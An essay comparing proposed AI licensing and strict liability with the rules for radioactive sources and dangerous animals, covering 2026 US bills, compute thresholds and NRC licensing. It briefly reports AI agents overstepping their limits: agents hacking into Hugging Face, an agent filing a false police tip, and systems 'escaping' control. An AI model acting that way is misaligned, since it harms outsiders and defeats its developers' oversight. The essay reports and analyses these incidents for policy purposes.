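# Licensing and owner liability for powerful AI: lessons from radioactive materials and dangerous animals

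## The comparison between AI, radioactive sources and dangerous animals

Licensing and strict liability are legal tools for controlling things that are useful but can badly hurt people who never agreed to the risk. Governments and courts have long applied them to radioactive materials and dangerous animals. Since at least 2016, lawyers have suggested applying them to artificial intelligence too. The suggestion reached the US Congress in 2026, after AI systems broke into outside organisations' computers.

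A hospital that wants a machine containing a sealed capsule of radioactive caesium, used to irradiate blood before transfusion, needs a licence before it can order one. To get the licence, it must satisfy a regulator about who will handle the source, how staff will shield it and lock it up, and where it will go when the hospital no longer wants it. The regulator checks these things before anyone has been harmed, in order to prevent harm.

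The relevant law on dangerous animals applies after harm has occurred. In many jurisdictions, if a tiger escapes and mauls a neighbour, its keeper must pay, however well built the cage was. This holds even if the tiger escaped because a latch broke from a weakness that no inspection would have found. The neighbour has to prove that the tiger caused the injury, but not that the keeper did anything wrong.

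A licensing authority can turn away an unfit applicant before any harm occurs, but only if it knows what to require. A court that awards damages does not need that expertise, because the keeper decides how strong a cage to build, or whether to keep a tiger at all, knowing that he will have to pay for any harm. But a right to damages is of little use to a victim if the keeper cannot be found or cannot pay, and money is poor compensation for a death. Legislators therefore often apply both licensing and liability to the same object.

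### The terms and the proposal

A licence is official permission to hold or do something otherwise forbidden. It must be obtained in advance and comes with conditions. Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Keith Porcaro (2026) explains in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that most American tort liability (the kind under which injured people sue for compensation) arises from negligence. Strict liability is liability for harm even if the person responsible took reasonable care. The keeper of an animal is the person the law treats as responsible for it, usually its owner or possessor.

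In AI, the developer is the organisation that trains a model and the deployer is the one that uses it. One firm can be both. A liability bill published by the Senate Judiciary Committee defines a deployer as anyone, "including a developer", who uses or operates an AI system for their own purposes or for use by a third party. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models, and legislators often define the class by the amount of computation used in training. *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, summarises a draft federal bill under which a company above a certain financial size becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts to train such a model, before it has anything to release. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, for instance by browsing websites or running programs.

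In its simplest form, the proposal for AI is that whoever controls a powerful system must contain it and answer for what it does, even if the system acted on its own. The last condition is the most important. A tiger's keeper is likewise liable because the tiger acts on its own.

A German court came close to this reasoning in June 2026, in a case about false information rather than physical danger. Google had argued that users could check its AI search summaries themselves and knew not to trust them blindly. The court still held Google liable and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google’s business activities", according to Bruce Schneier's *AI and Liability* (2026).

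### Who has made the comparison

Matthew Scherer, who ran a blog on law and AI, made an early version of this comparison in *Digital Analogues (Intro)* (2016). He expected American courts to settle AI liability before Congress did. Because courts reason by analogy, he looked for what an AI system most resembles and offered five candidates: a corporation, an animal, an employee, a child and a prisoner.

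The comparison with animals offers two possible liability rules for AI. Under the wild-animal rule, if Farmer Jones's pet wolf escapes and kills two of Farmer Smith's chickens, Jones must pay even if the wolf had always been tame. Under the known-propensity rule, liability depends on what the owner knew about the particular animal. If Jones's pet is a Chihuahua, Smith may get nothing unless he can show that it had been violent before. Scherer suggested that courts might apply the wild-animal rule to autonomous weapons and the known-propensity rule to systems that seem innocuous or have a proven safety record.

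Scherer used the comparison to sort AI systems, only some of which would be comparable to wolves. This works for a weapon or a chess program, but less well for a frontier model, since the same model can draft a letter and attack a computer network. Scherer's later law review article, *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), discusses the legal status of autonomous systems at greater length.

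Anat Lior, another legal scholar, also wanted strict liability for AI but thought animals were the wrong model. In a 2020 article, she preferred the rule that makes employers pay for harm their employees cause at work, even when the employer was not at fault. That rule normally applies only if the employee did something wrongful, so a court applying it to AI would need some idea of what counts as wrongful conduct by a program. The wild-animal rule has no such requirement, because a tiger's owner is liable for the harm it causes even if it behaved as tigers normally do.

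*Your AI Breaks It?* (2024), by the law professor Gabriel Weil, compares developing frontier AI to keeping a tiger or blasting with dynamite, which are dangerous even when done carefully. Weil concludes that developers should pay for the harm their systems cause, without proof of carelessness. He deliberately applies only the liability rules for such activities to AI, not the licensing rules. He thinks no regulator could at present write rules that would make frontier AI safe, short of a global ban above some level of capability. He keeps requiring approval in advance, as medicines do, as a possible fallback.

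In July 2026, Porcaro compared advanced AI to nuclear waste. He argues that handling nuclear waste is hazardous even when every precaution is in place, and that the same is true of advanced AI because its safeguards will always be imperfect. He would let victims recover their full loss from either the company hosting a model or the person using it. It is a little odd that he takes only strict liability from nuclear waste, since licensing is a large part of how governments control it. He concedes that courts have traditionally reserved strict liability for activities that threaten bodies and property, whereas AI agents have so far mostly broken into computers and taken data.

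*Tiger King vs. AI Tiger King* (Solove, 2026), published at the end of October 2026, is the angriest version of the comparison and covers both licensing and liability. Daniel Solove, a law professor at George Washington University, begins with news reports that AI had "escaped" and "acted on its own". The coverage reminded him of *The Terminator*, the film in which an AI tries to wipe out humanity, but he thought a better guide was *Tiger King*, a 2020 Netflix series about privately owned tiger parks in the United States. Its viewers, he points out, never forgot that the park owners were responsible. If a tiger escapes and mauls someone, its keeper is strictly liable, and nobody blames the tiger. He adds that people would be outraged that "any random guy" could keep tigers for profit. Within a few years of the series, Congress passed the Big Cat Public Safety Act, which bans private ownership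 of tigers outside accredited zoos but exempts existing owners, an exemption Solove regrets.

Solove sees the opposite with AI. In his view, companies let almost anyone use their models for almost any purpose, with hardly any controls except their own, and when something goes wrong the public marvels at how powerful the machine has become. He quotes the AI company Anthropic, which warned in its stock market flotation filing that the cost of a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what any single insurer, and potentially the whole insurance industry, could cover. This might leave the company with large uninsured losses. Solove finds it outrageous that the law lets a company proceed under those conditions.

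His point about blame seems right. However independently a system behaves, some organisation built it and some organisation let it run. The claim that the law handles tigers more sanely is less convincing. Tiger parks operated openly for years under rules that Solove himself calls too loose, and Congress acted only after a television series. The public also loses very little when private tigers are banned, while a similar ban on AI would take away something that many people and businesses use. Solove does not ask for such a ban or propose a regime of his own, and he refers readers to other writers.

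Sorting came back in the same month with the "canine agentic framework", which Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, describes. Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, took the idea from medieval English animal law. They classify an AI system by the risk it poses and by whether some person or organisation can answer for it:

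| | Someone answers for it | Nobody clearly does |
|---|---|---|
| **Low risk** | Pomeranian: a city's advice chatbot | Fox: an open-source model that thousands of developers have copied and altered |
| **High risk** | Pit bull: a system that ranks emergency patients | Wolf: a network of agents that earns money and creates more agents |

New York City's chatbot for businesses is a real example of the Pomeranian case. Its answers to employers included the false claim that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. Nobody at City Hall wrote that claim into the program, but under the framework the city still has to correct it and compensate anyone it hurt.

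Wolves complicate the comparison between AI and tigers. The medieval English set out to exterminate wolves rather than look for their owners. Unlike a caged tiger, an AI system that has escaped everyone's control may have no keeper in any useful sense. Farrar's example is the July 2026 episode in which agents from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. That example is debatable, because OpenAI had built the agents and was testing them at the time, which makes the episode look more like a case of a tiger with a careless keeper.

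By the autumn the comparison had spread beyond lawyers. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, used the tiger to explain strict liability to *Fortune*'s business readers. In November Deven Desai, in *‘Strict liability’*, argued for it to a general audience, saying it would move the risk from the public to the companies hoping to make fortunes.

### How it became a political question in 2026

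The Hugging Face episode was one of several in which AI agents acted against outsiders. In October Anthropic disclosed that one of its own agents had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The Trump administration did not want new rules and said liability would keep the companies careful.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a television interview in September that the Hugging Face episode was the "responsibility of the OpenAI management", according to Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*. He accused the AI companies of warning about extinction while asking the government for a "liability shield", which he refused to give them, and said they could slow down whenever they liked. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him telling Congress the same month that the best way to guarantee safety was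 that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, likewise argued that existing liability law would work better than new rules, according to Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*.

Nearly all of the administration's other measures were voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary federal reviews of frontier models. In late September, AI executives signed a commitment to safety values that President Trump called "morally binding". On 9 October, a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm. Kahn judged this the closest the administration had come to requiring anything of them.

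Bessent and Solove both blame the people and not the machine, but they defend different rules. The existing law that Bessent and Sacks rely on is mostly negligence law. Someone whose files an AI agent destroyed would have to show that a company was careless, and Eastland found few precedents on how careful an AI company has to be. It is also unclear which company to sue, because the developer and the user both shape what a model does. Criminal law has a gap too, because the main federal hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to attribute to an agent acting alone. Weil told Bloomberg that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that current law might hold nobody responsible.

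Members of Congress from both parties tried to close these gaps. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing in mid-September for a vote on their bill, which would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI. On 30 September Hawley chaired a hearing, covered in Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). He compared agents to any other product and said that if a company makes one recklessly and it shuts down a bank or a hospital emergency room, the makers should be responsible. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, testified that state tort law was flexible enough to cover some of these cases, but he urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. Most of the other Republicans on the panel worried more about falling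 behind China.

The next day, Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced a bill to make the operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. The Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026) explains in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* that an operator would be liable if it knew that the agent would recklessly cause hacking damage, and a developer would be liable if it failed to install reasonable safeguards when it knew, or should have known, that the agent could hack.

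A week later Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The draft would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. The same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee presented a framework on "catastrophic" AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

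In Scherer's terms, Trahan would treat the developer as the owner of a wolf. Hawley and Murphy would treat the developer more like the owner of a Chihuahua, because liability would depend largely on what the developer knew. They would be more lenient than that, however, because a developer with reasonable safeguards would not be liable.

### The steps in building such a regime

A law based on this comparison must first define which AI systems are dangerous enough to need a licence, and then who may hold them. Rules on who may hold radioactive sources and wild animals have been in use for decades, while the rules for AI developers are newer and many exist only as drafts. A licence also needs conditions. The main one is containment, which means something different for a program that can copy itself than for a capsule of radioactive material or an animal.

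Liability comes next because it covers cases where containment has failed. The legislator must choose between negligence and strict liability, and then identify the keeper, which is hard when one company trains a model, a second runs it and strangers hold copies. The keeper must also be able to pay, and Anthropic's own filing is a reason to doubt that a keeper could. The last question is whether the evidence shows that licences and strict liability have made radioactive sources and dangerous animals less harmful, and so whether these rules are worth copying.

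## Deciding what is dangerous enough to regulate

A law can define a dangerous thing by a measurement, by a list of kinds, or by what the particular thing has already done. Governments use measurements for radioactive sources, species lists for wild animals, and both breed lists and individual records for dogs. Measurements and lists let governments step in before anyone gets hurt, whereas a dog's record often starts when it bites someone.

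### Radioactive sources: a measured quantity

The activity of a radioactive source is the number of its atoms that decay each second. Large sources have activities of several terabecquerels (TBq), each equal to a trillion decays per second. Activity alone is a poor guide to danger because some isotopes do far more harm per decay than others. In *Categorization of Radioactive Sources*, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose safety standards many countries adopt, therefore divides a source's activity, A, by a danger value, D, for its isotope.

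D is the activity at which an uncontrolled source could kill or permanently injure someone. The agency calculated it from imagined accidents. In some, a person carries the bare source in the hand for an hour or in a pocket for ten hours, or spends days near it in a room. In others, a fire or explosion scatters the material and people inhale it, swallow it or get it on their skin. For each isotope, the agency worked out how much material would deliver a set dose, such as 1 gray (the unit of absorbed radiation) to the bone marrow within two days, and used the smallest amount as D. D is 0.03 TBq for cobalt-60, 0.1 TBq for caesium-137 and 2,000 TBq for tritium, a weakly radioactive form of hydrogen.

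The ratio A/D then places the source in one of five categories:

| Category | A/D | Typical sources | Effect of being close to it without shielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 or more | Industrial sterilisers, radiotherapy machines | Probably fatal within minutes to an hour |
| 2 | 10 to 1,000 | Sources for X-raying welds and pipes | Possibly fatal within hours to days |
| 3 | 1 to 10 | Stronger industrial gauges | Possibly fatal within days to weeks, though unlikely |
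| 4 | 0.01 to 1 | Bone scanners, static eliminators | Permanent injury very unlikely |
| 5 | Below 0.01, but above the exemption limit | Some laboratory instruments | No permanent injury |

A well-known example is the caesium-137 source that scavengers took from an abandoned clinic in Goiânia, Brazil, in 1987. Dividing its activity of 50.9 TBq by 0.1 TBq gives a ratio of 509, which alone would put it in Category 2. But the source came from a radiotherapy machine, and the IAEA puts such machines in Category 1 whatever their ratio. The IAEA's examples of caesium radiotherapy sources have ratios of about 190 to 560, so they would all be in Category 2 by ratio alone.

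The agency makes other adjustments of this kind. It puts all nuclear batteries that generate electricity from radioactive heat in Category 1, partly because they often stand unattended in remote places. It moves some weak industrial radiography sources up to Category 2, because that trade has had relatively many accidents, and moves some cobalt gauges down from Category 2 to Category 3. National regulators can make further changes when they know how a source is built or used, and they can add up the ratios of sources kept in the same room.

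The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets its thresholds in *Appendix A to Part 37*, using only a source's isotope and activity. Caesium-137 enters Category 1 at 100 TBq, so the Goiânia source would be in Category 2 in the United States and Category 1 under the IAEA's guide, although both systems start from the same danger value. The American rule is easier for an inspector to apply, but the IAEA's takes better account of where sources end up and who might find them.

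The ratio also looks more exact than it is. The boundary at 1 follows from the definition of D, and at 10 a source could threaten life in a fairly short time. The agency chose the boundaries at 1,000 and 0.01 largely from experience and professional judgement. It left the risk of later cancers out of D, and left out cleanup costs because they vary between countries. It also advises against subdividing the categories, since that would suggest a precision the method lacks.

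According to the IAEA, the first version of the scheme had only three categories and covered a limited range of uses. The five-category guide dates from 2005, and the IAEA still publishes that edition. The danger values are used more widely than the guide itself. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2013/59/Euratom* (2013) uses them to define a "high-activity" source for any isotope not listed in its own table.

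### Wild animals and dogs: lists of kinds

Britain's Dangerous Wild Animals Act 1976 identifies dangerous animals by a schedule of species and larger groups, including tigers, crocodiles and cobras, rather than by measuring danger, for which no unit exists. An animal of a listed kind counts as dangerous even if its keeper raised it by hand and it has never injured anyone.

A schedule of species is crude, but people can apply it without much expertise. A buyer can look up the species before paying, and a council officer does not have to judge the animal's temper. Ministers can change the schedule without a new Act of Parliament. In 2007 they removed raccoons and sloths, among others, and added several snakes.

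Hybrids are harder to classify, because the schedule has to define how much wild ancestry requires a licence. The first cross between a domestic cat and a listed wild cat generally needs one, while later generations generally do not. A similar problem arises with AI models that developers build by altering or imitating other models.

All dogs belong to one species, so a species list cannot separate the dangerous ones from the rest. Parliament tried listing dangerous dogs by breed instead. The Dangerous Dogs Act 1991 banned pit bull terriers and Japanese tosas, and ministers soon added the dogo Argentino and the fila Brasileiro. They added the XL Bully in England and Wales at the end of 2023, after a series of fatal attacks.

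Many of these dogs have no pedigree papers, and Britain's Kennel Club does not recognise the pit bull as a breed. The Act therefore covers any dog "of the type" known as the pit bull terrier. In 1993 the High Court held that "type" is wider than "breed", and that a dog can belong to the type if it has a substantial number of the features in an American breed standard. For the XL Bully, the government wrote its own description, which includes a minimum shoulder height of 51 centimetres for an adult male and 48 for an adult female.

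Whether a dog is banned therefore depends mostly on what it looks like. A crossbreed with no pit bull ancestor can fall under the ban, and only some puppies in a litter may grow up to be banned. Someone who buys a puppy may not know for months whether owning it is a crime. If the case goes to court, the owner must prove that the dog is not of the banned type.

A breed list works as a safety rule only if appearance predicts danger well enough to justify these mistakes. The ban also doesn't cover a dangerous dog of an unlisted breed, even if that dog has frightened many people. Whether breed bans have reduced bites is a separate question that has to be answered from injury records.

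### Dogs with a record: judging the individual

Texas judges each dog individually. Its law defines a dog as dangerous if, without provocation, it attacks and injures someone outside its enclosure or behaves in a way that makes a person reasonably believe it will attack and injure them. The state bars cities and counties from adding breed-specific restrictions. England bans some breeds, but under the Dogs Act 1871 magistrates can also act against an individual dog of any breed if it is dangerous and its owner fails to control it.

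Judging each dog by its behaviour avoids arguments about head shape and shoulder height, and is fairer to the owner of a gentle pit bull. Its weakness, which the known-propensity rule shares, is that the evidence often comes only after someone has been hurt. Most societies accept this for dogs because most dogs never seriously hurt anyone and most first bites are not fatal. Waiting for an injury would be an absurd way to regulate a caesium source, and nobody proposes it for tigers.

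Past behaviour is in one respect better evidence about AI models than about dogs. If one Labrador bites a postman, that gives us no new reason to suspect the Labrador next door. But copies of a model with the same parameters tend to behave alike in the same circumstances, so if one copy carries out a hacking attack, the others may do the same. However, developers often replace and retrain their models, and one version's good record may reveal little about the next.

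### The thresholds in use or proposed for AI

The most common threshold for AI is the amount of computation used in training, measured in arithmetic operations. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, applies to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth as many, but the developer can contest the presumption. Anthropic (2026) also proposed 10²⁵ in its policy recommendations, the *Advanced AI Framework*.

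A developer can estimate this number before training begins, because it has to plan the run and obtain the chips. The number doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the finished model, and it is somewhat related to danger, since models trained with more computation have usually been more capable. In the IAEA's terms, however, it is an A without a D, because nobody has worked out how many operations make a model capable of seriously injuring someone. The answer would also vary with what the developer trained the model to do.

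The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, tried to fill part of this gap in its model bill. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. It also requires that the model be general-purpose, which excludes single-task tools, and powerful enough to cause catastrophic harm. The bill thus combines a measured quantity with the kind of model, much as the IAEA combines the ratio with the source's use. But a court would have to decide whether a model is "powerful enough", which is the hardest part.

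Many proposals also set a threshold for company size. California puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a federal bill described by Roll Call uses the same threshold. This spares universities and small firms the cost of compliance, but revenue has little to do with how dangerous a model is. No one would classify a hospital's caesium sources by the hospital's revenue, and a well-funded laboratory that has not yet sold anything could train a very dangerous model. Anthropic's framework covers that case by including developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A developer must still exceed the computation threshold.

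A threshold based on measured capability would track the danger most closely. Testers might check whether a model can give useful help to someone building a biological weapon, or break into a defended computer network. Companies have used such thresholds in their own policies. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company deploy a model with its ordinary safeguards only if the model was far enough below certain capability thresholds. If the model had passed one, Anthropic had to add stronger safeguards before deploying it.

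But capability is much harder to measure than the activity of a radioactive source. A test result depends on the questions, the tools the testers give the model and the effort they put into drawing out its abilities. If a model fails a test, the testers may just not have found the right approach. The rules also change quickly. Anthropic published six versions of its policy between September 2023 and April 2026. Frequent revision is sensible in a new field, but it would be awkward in a statute that other companies had to follow.

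### Tests that apply before harm and tests that apply after it

The most widely reported AI thresholds are numbers of deaths and sums of money, which look alike and are easy to confuse. Some let the government act in advance when a harm of that size might happen, while the Future of Life Institute's determine who pays after one has happened.

The best-known example of a test in advance is in a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress and Politico published in October 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

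A risk of ten deaths and 41 serious injuries would be enough to trigger Anthropic's draft AI safety bill, even if nobody had died yet. The Tom's Hardware headline, *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*, mentions deaths but not injuries.

The three main tests work as follows:

| Proposal | Harm in question | When the test applies | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal bill described by Roll Call | Foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Before harm | The developer must assess the risk and publish how it does so |
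| Anthropic's draft, as reported by Stanciuc | Foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Before harm | The government can ask a court to block the model |
| Model bill of the Future of Life Institute | At least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure | After harm | The developer must pay, even if it took reasonable care |

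The numbers in the first two rows are almost the same, but "material" and "imminent" mean very different things. A one per cent chance that a model will help someone start an epidemic within five years is surely material but hardly imminent. The draft would also make the government prove its case to a federal judge. Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would owe no deference to the Commerce Department or to independent evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to its developer and users. In theory, a test this strict lets the government act before harm occurs, but the government might not have the necessary proof until it was almost too late.

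An Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft as representing the company's June framework, according to Tom's Hardware. The draft's threshold only partly matches that framework. The framework defined catastrophic risk as "foreseeable and material", following California. One of its options would let a regulator act when an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even if the harm was not imminent. After the criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite the draft's wording on state laws and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other objections.

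The Future of Life Institute's test doesn't require prediction, because a court can count deaths after they happen. But if a model killed 99 people and did no other damage, their families would have to rely on existing law, while one more death would make the developer strictly liable. Victims can add up harm over any 12 months, which helps when many small incidents have the same cause, but the first victims may not know for some time which rule applies to them. The bill also covers only models above 10²⁶ operations, so it would not apply to a smaller model that killed a thousand people.

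All these thresholds are high by the standards of the older regimes. The IAEA calls a source dangerous if it could permanently injure one person who carried it in a pocket. The Goiânia accident killed four people, far fewer than 50 or 100. Supporters of the AI thresholds can fairly answer that they are defining a catastrophe to justify unusual measures, and that ordinary law still applies to lesser harms. The institute's bill explicitly leaves negligence and product liability claims in place. Even so, a legislator who modelled AI rules on those for tigers or caesium would set a much lower threshold than these proposals do.

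### How far the comparison with radioactivity holds

Radioactivity is unusually easy to regulate with numerical thresholds. It has an agreed unit, instruments can measure it, and it declines on a known schedule. Caesium-137 loses half its activity about every 30 years, so an activity of A₀ today will be A₀ × 2^(−t/30) after t years. The Goiânia source, starting at 509 times the danger value, would take about 170 years to fall to 10 times that value and about 270 years to fall to the value itself. Under European rules, a source leaves the high-activity class once it decays below the threshold, according to *High Activity Sealed Sources (HASS) Radioactivity Thresholds* by the radiation consultancy Ionactive.

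With AI the change goes the other way. Developers keep finding more efficient ways to train models, so a given capability takes fewer operations each year. If the number needed halved annually, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 10²⁵ in a little over three years. A threshold fixed at 10²⁶ would still cover the largest new models, but not models trained with less computation that were just as dangerous as those it originally covered. Anthropic accepts that the computation needed for a dangerous model may fall, and says that a threshold based on capability may eventually make sense.

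A model can also become more or less dangerous after its original training, while the total amount of computation used to train it hardly changes. A model that can only answer questions becomes much more dangerous when someone lets it run programs and browse the web. The instructions it is given also affect how dangerous it is. A little extra training, using a tiny fraction of the original computation, can remove its habit of refusing harmful requests. Training computation is also the same whether one copy of the model is running or a million are, whereas the IAEA lets regulators add up the radioactive sources in one room.

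This difference is real but easy to exaggerate, because the danger of caesium also depends on circumstances. A capsule that harms nobody nearby while it is inside a working radiotherapy machine can kill someone who carries it in a trouser pocket. The IAEA therefore calculated D for a source without shielding or supervision. AI testers could likewise examine a model with its safeguards off and with good tools. They would still face a difficulty the IAEA did not, because the ways to misuse a general-purpose model are open-ended and new tools keep adding to them, while a capsule can irradiate someone in only a limited number of ways.

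The best defence of a computation threshold is that it can select which models get a closer look without having to measure their danger. The IAEA uses its ratio in a similar way, for a first ranking that officials then adjust for use and accident history. Under Anthropic's framework, a developer that crosses the thresholds must likewise test its models, and the tests are supposed to show how dangerous they are.

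I find this defence persuasive when crossing the threshold leads only to an examination.

If a harmless model crosses the training-compute threshold, its developer has to pay for some testing, which a company that can fund such a training run can afford. Wrongly catching a harmless model would be much more serious if crossing the threshold meant a ban. The threshold can therefore be fairly low when the consequence is mild, which is an argument for triggering testing at 10²⁵ rather than 10²⁶ floating-point operations.

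A threshold still fails if dangerous models fall below it, because nobody will examine them. Someone has to keep updating the threshold or add other ways of selecting models. Anthropic recommended in June that a government agency review the criteria for covered developers at least once a year. According to Hashim, the leaked draft is much more rigid, since the Commerce Department could never set standards for what counts as a safe model and, with many state laws overridden, only Congress could strengthen the rules. British ministers have more freedom to revise the list of dangerous wild animals, even though those animals change much more slowly than AI models.

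## Licensing people to hold radioactive sources and wild animals

A licence can cover a person, a place, an item or a use, and most licences for dangerous things combine several of these. American licences for radioactive material and British council licences for wild animals each cover both the holder and the premises. In 2022, the US Congress went further and banned most private ownership of tigers and other big cats.

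### A US application from start to finish

The NRC licenses "byproduct material" under Part 30 of its regulations, eCFR's *Rules of General Applicability to Domestic Licensing of Byproduct Material*. Nobody may make, own, use or transfer this material without authority. The term covers most radioactive material from reactors and particle accelerators, including the caesium in a hospital's blood irradiator.

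The smallest amounts of radioactive material need no licence. Anyone can own a smoke detector containing up to one microcurie (37,000 decays per second) of americium-241, though the company that distributes the detectors needs a licence. People may not combine exempt quantities to make a stronger source. A separate exemption for glowing products that contain tritium excludes toys and jewellery, because the NRC will not accept even a very small risk for a frivolous purpose.

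Above these amounts, some holders have a general licence, which the regulation grants to anyone who meets its conditions. They do not need to apply, although some must register. Many factories hold their measuring gauges under a general licence.

The hospital with the blood irradiator needs a specific licence, which the NRC issues to a named applicant. The hospital fills in a form, pays a fee and identifies the source by its manufacturer and model, so officials can look up a design they have already reviewed. Some applicants must also show they can pay to clean up the site, or submit an emergency plan. The applicant normally names a radiation safety officer, a trained person who runs the safety programme day to day.

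The NRC then applies three main tests. The purpose must be one that the Atomic Energy Act allows, the equipment and facilities must be adequate to protect health and property, and the applicant must have the training and experience to use the material safely. Further tests apply to some uses, such as medicine and industrial X-raying. An applicant who meets them all is entitled to the licence, because the regulation says the application "will be approved". In most cases, the hospital doesn't have to show that it needs caesium or that an X-ray machine couldn't do the same job.

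The hospital may use the irradiator only at the locations and for the purposes listed in its licence. To move it to an unlisted building or use it for something else, the hospital must apply for an amendment and pass the same tests. It also needs the NRC's written consent to transfer the licence, even through a change in who controls the organisation. The NRC can add conditions later, inspect the site, and suspend or revoke the licence. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis, the NRC took 73 of the more serious kinds of enforcement action in 2024 and 71 in 2025, but those totals are not limited to holders of radioactive sources.

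An organisation with a good record can get more freedom. eCFR sets out a licence "of broad scope" for applicants who have already worked with radioactive material and have their own management controls. A large university with such a licence can approve many new experiments through an internal committee. The NRC then relies on its judgement of the organisation instead of judging each use.

Most American licence holders get their licences from a state rather than the NRC. Federal law lets a state take over the licensing of most radioactive material if its programme is adequate and compatible with the federal one. In a proposed rule of May 2026, the NRC (2026) counted 40 of these "Agreement States", with about 20,000 licence holders, and about 2,700 specific licences issued by the NRC itself. The NRC reviews the state programmes periodically. A state can be stricter than the NRC, and this made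 a difference when investigators tested the system.

### Checking buyers and tracking sources

A licence is of little use if a supplier will sell to someone who doesn't have one. Part 30 therefore requires the seller to verify that the buyer's licence covers the type, form and quantity of material in the order. The seller can call the regulator, but can also rely on a copy of the licence or a written statement from the buyer. In an emergency, a spoken statement is enough if the buyer confirms it in writing within ten days.

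The rules are stricter for the strongest sources, those in Categories 1 and 2 of the international scheme. For these, the seller must check with the regulator or use the License Verification System, an online service the NRC introduced in 2013.

Since January 2009, the National Source Tracking System has also recorded who holds each of these sources. Licence holders have until the end of the next business day to report that they have made, shipped, received, dismantled or disposed of one. The record includes the isotope, activity, serial number and address. The system shows if a source has left one licence holder and not reached the next, but it does not track the source's location during transport.

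Category 3 sources are outside the tracking system, even though they can permanently injure someone who handles them. NRC staff recommended including them in 2009, but the commissioners split two to two, so the proposal failed.

### The undercover tests

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has published the results of three undercover tests of this licensing system. Kutz, Aloise and Cooney (2007) described the first to a Senate subcommittee in *Nuclear Security*.

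The investigators set up two companies that existed only on paper and sent almost identical applications to the NRC and to an Agreement State. PBS News Hour (2007) identified the states as West Virginia, where the NRC did the licensing, and Maryland, which did its own. An NRC examiner telephoned about gaps in the application and asked the company to certify that it would return its machines to the office between jobs. The company had no office, but the investigators faxed the certificate anyway. The licence arrived about four weeks after they applied. Apart from training as a radiation safety officer, they found everything they needed on the NRC's website.

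In Maryland, the examiner said she would visit the company before granting a licence, so the investigators withdrew their application. Maryland routinely made such visits, whereas NRC guidance treated them as optional if nothing looked suspicious.

The NRC issued the licence on ordinary paper. An NRC commissioner told the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that the original licence allowed the company to buy only four or five asphalt-testing gauges, a Category 4 quantity. The investigators altered it to remove the limit and faxed it to two suppliers. Both offered to sell, and one proposed twice as many gauges at a discount. Together the orders would have reached Category 3.

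The NRC stopped licensing new applicants while it worked out what to change, and then required every new applicant to receive a visit or attend a meeting. It also thought GAO had exaggerated the danger. The NRC (2007) compared the radiation from a bomb made with these gauges to that of a CAT scan.

For GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016), investigators tested the new visits. They created three companies, rented an empty unit for each, and applied for a source just below the Category 2 threshold. They deliberately left the units bare. GAO had designed the companies to fail the inspection, according to a statement quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Two failed, but at the third an official accepted the investigators' assurances, and they got a licence.

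They then ordered one source with the real licence and another, from a different supplier, with an altered copy. The two sources would have contained 32 curies of americium, according to NRC's *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation*, twice the amount that counts as Category 2. The visits were an improvement on 2007, when the NRC sent no one. But an inspector who approves an empty building has missed something basic, and three visits are too few to show how often that happens.

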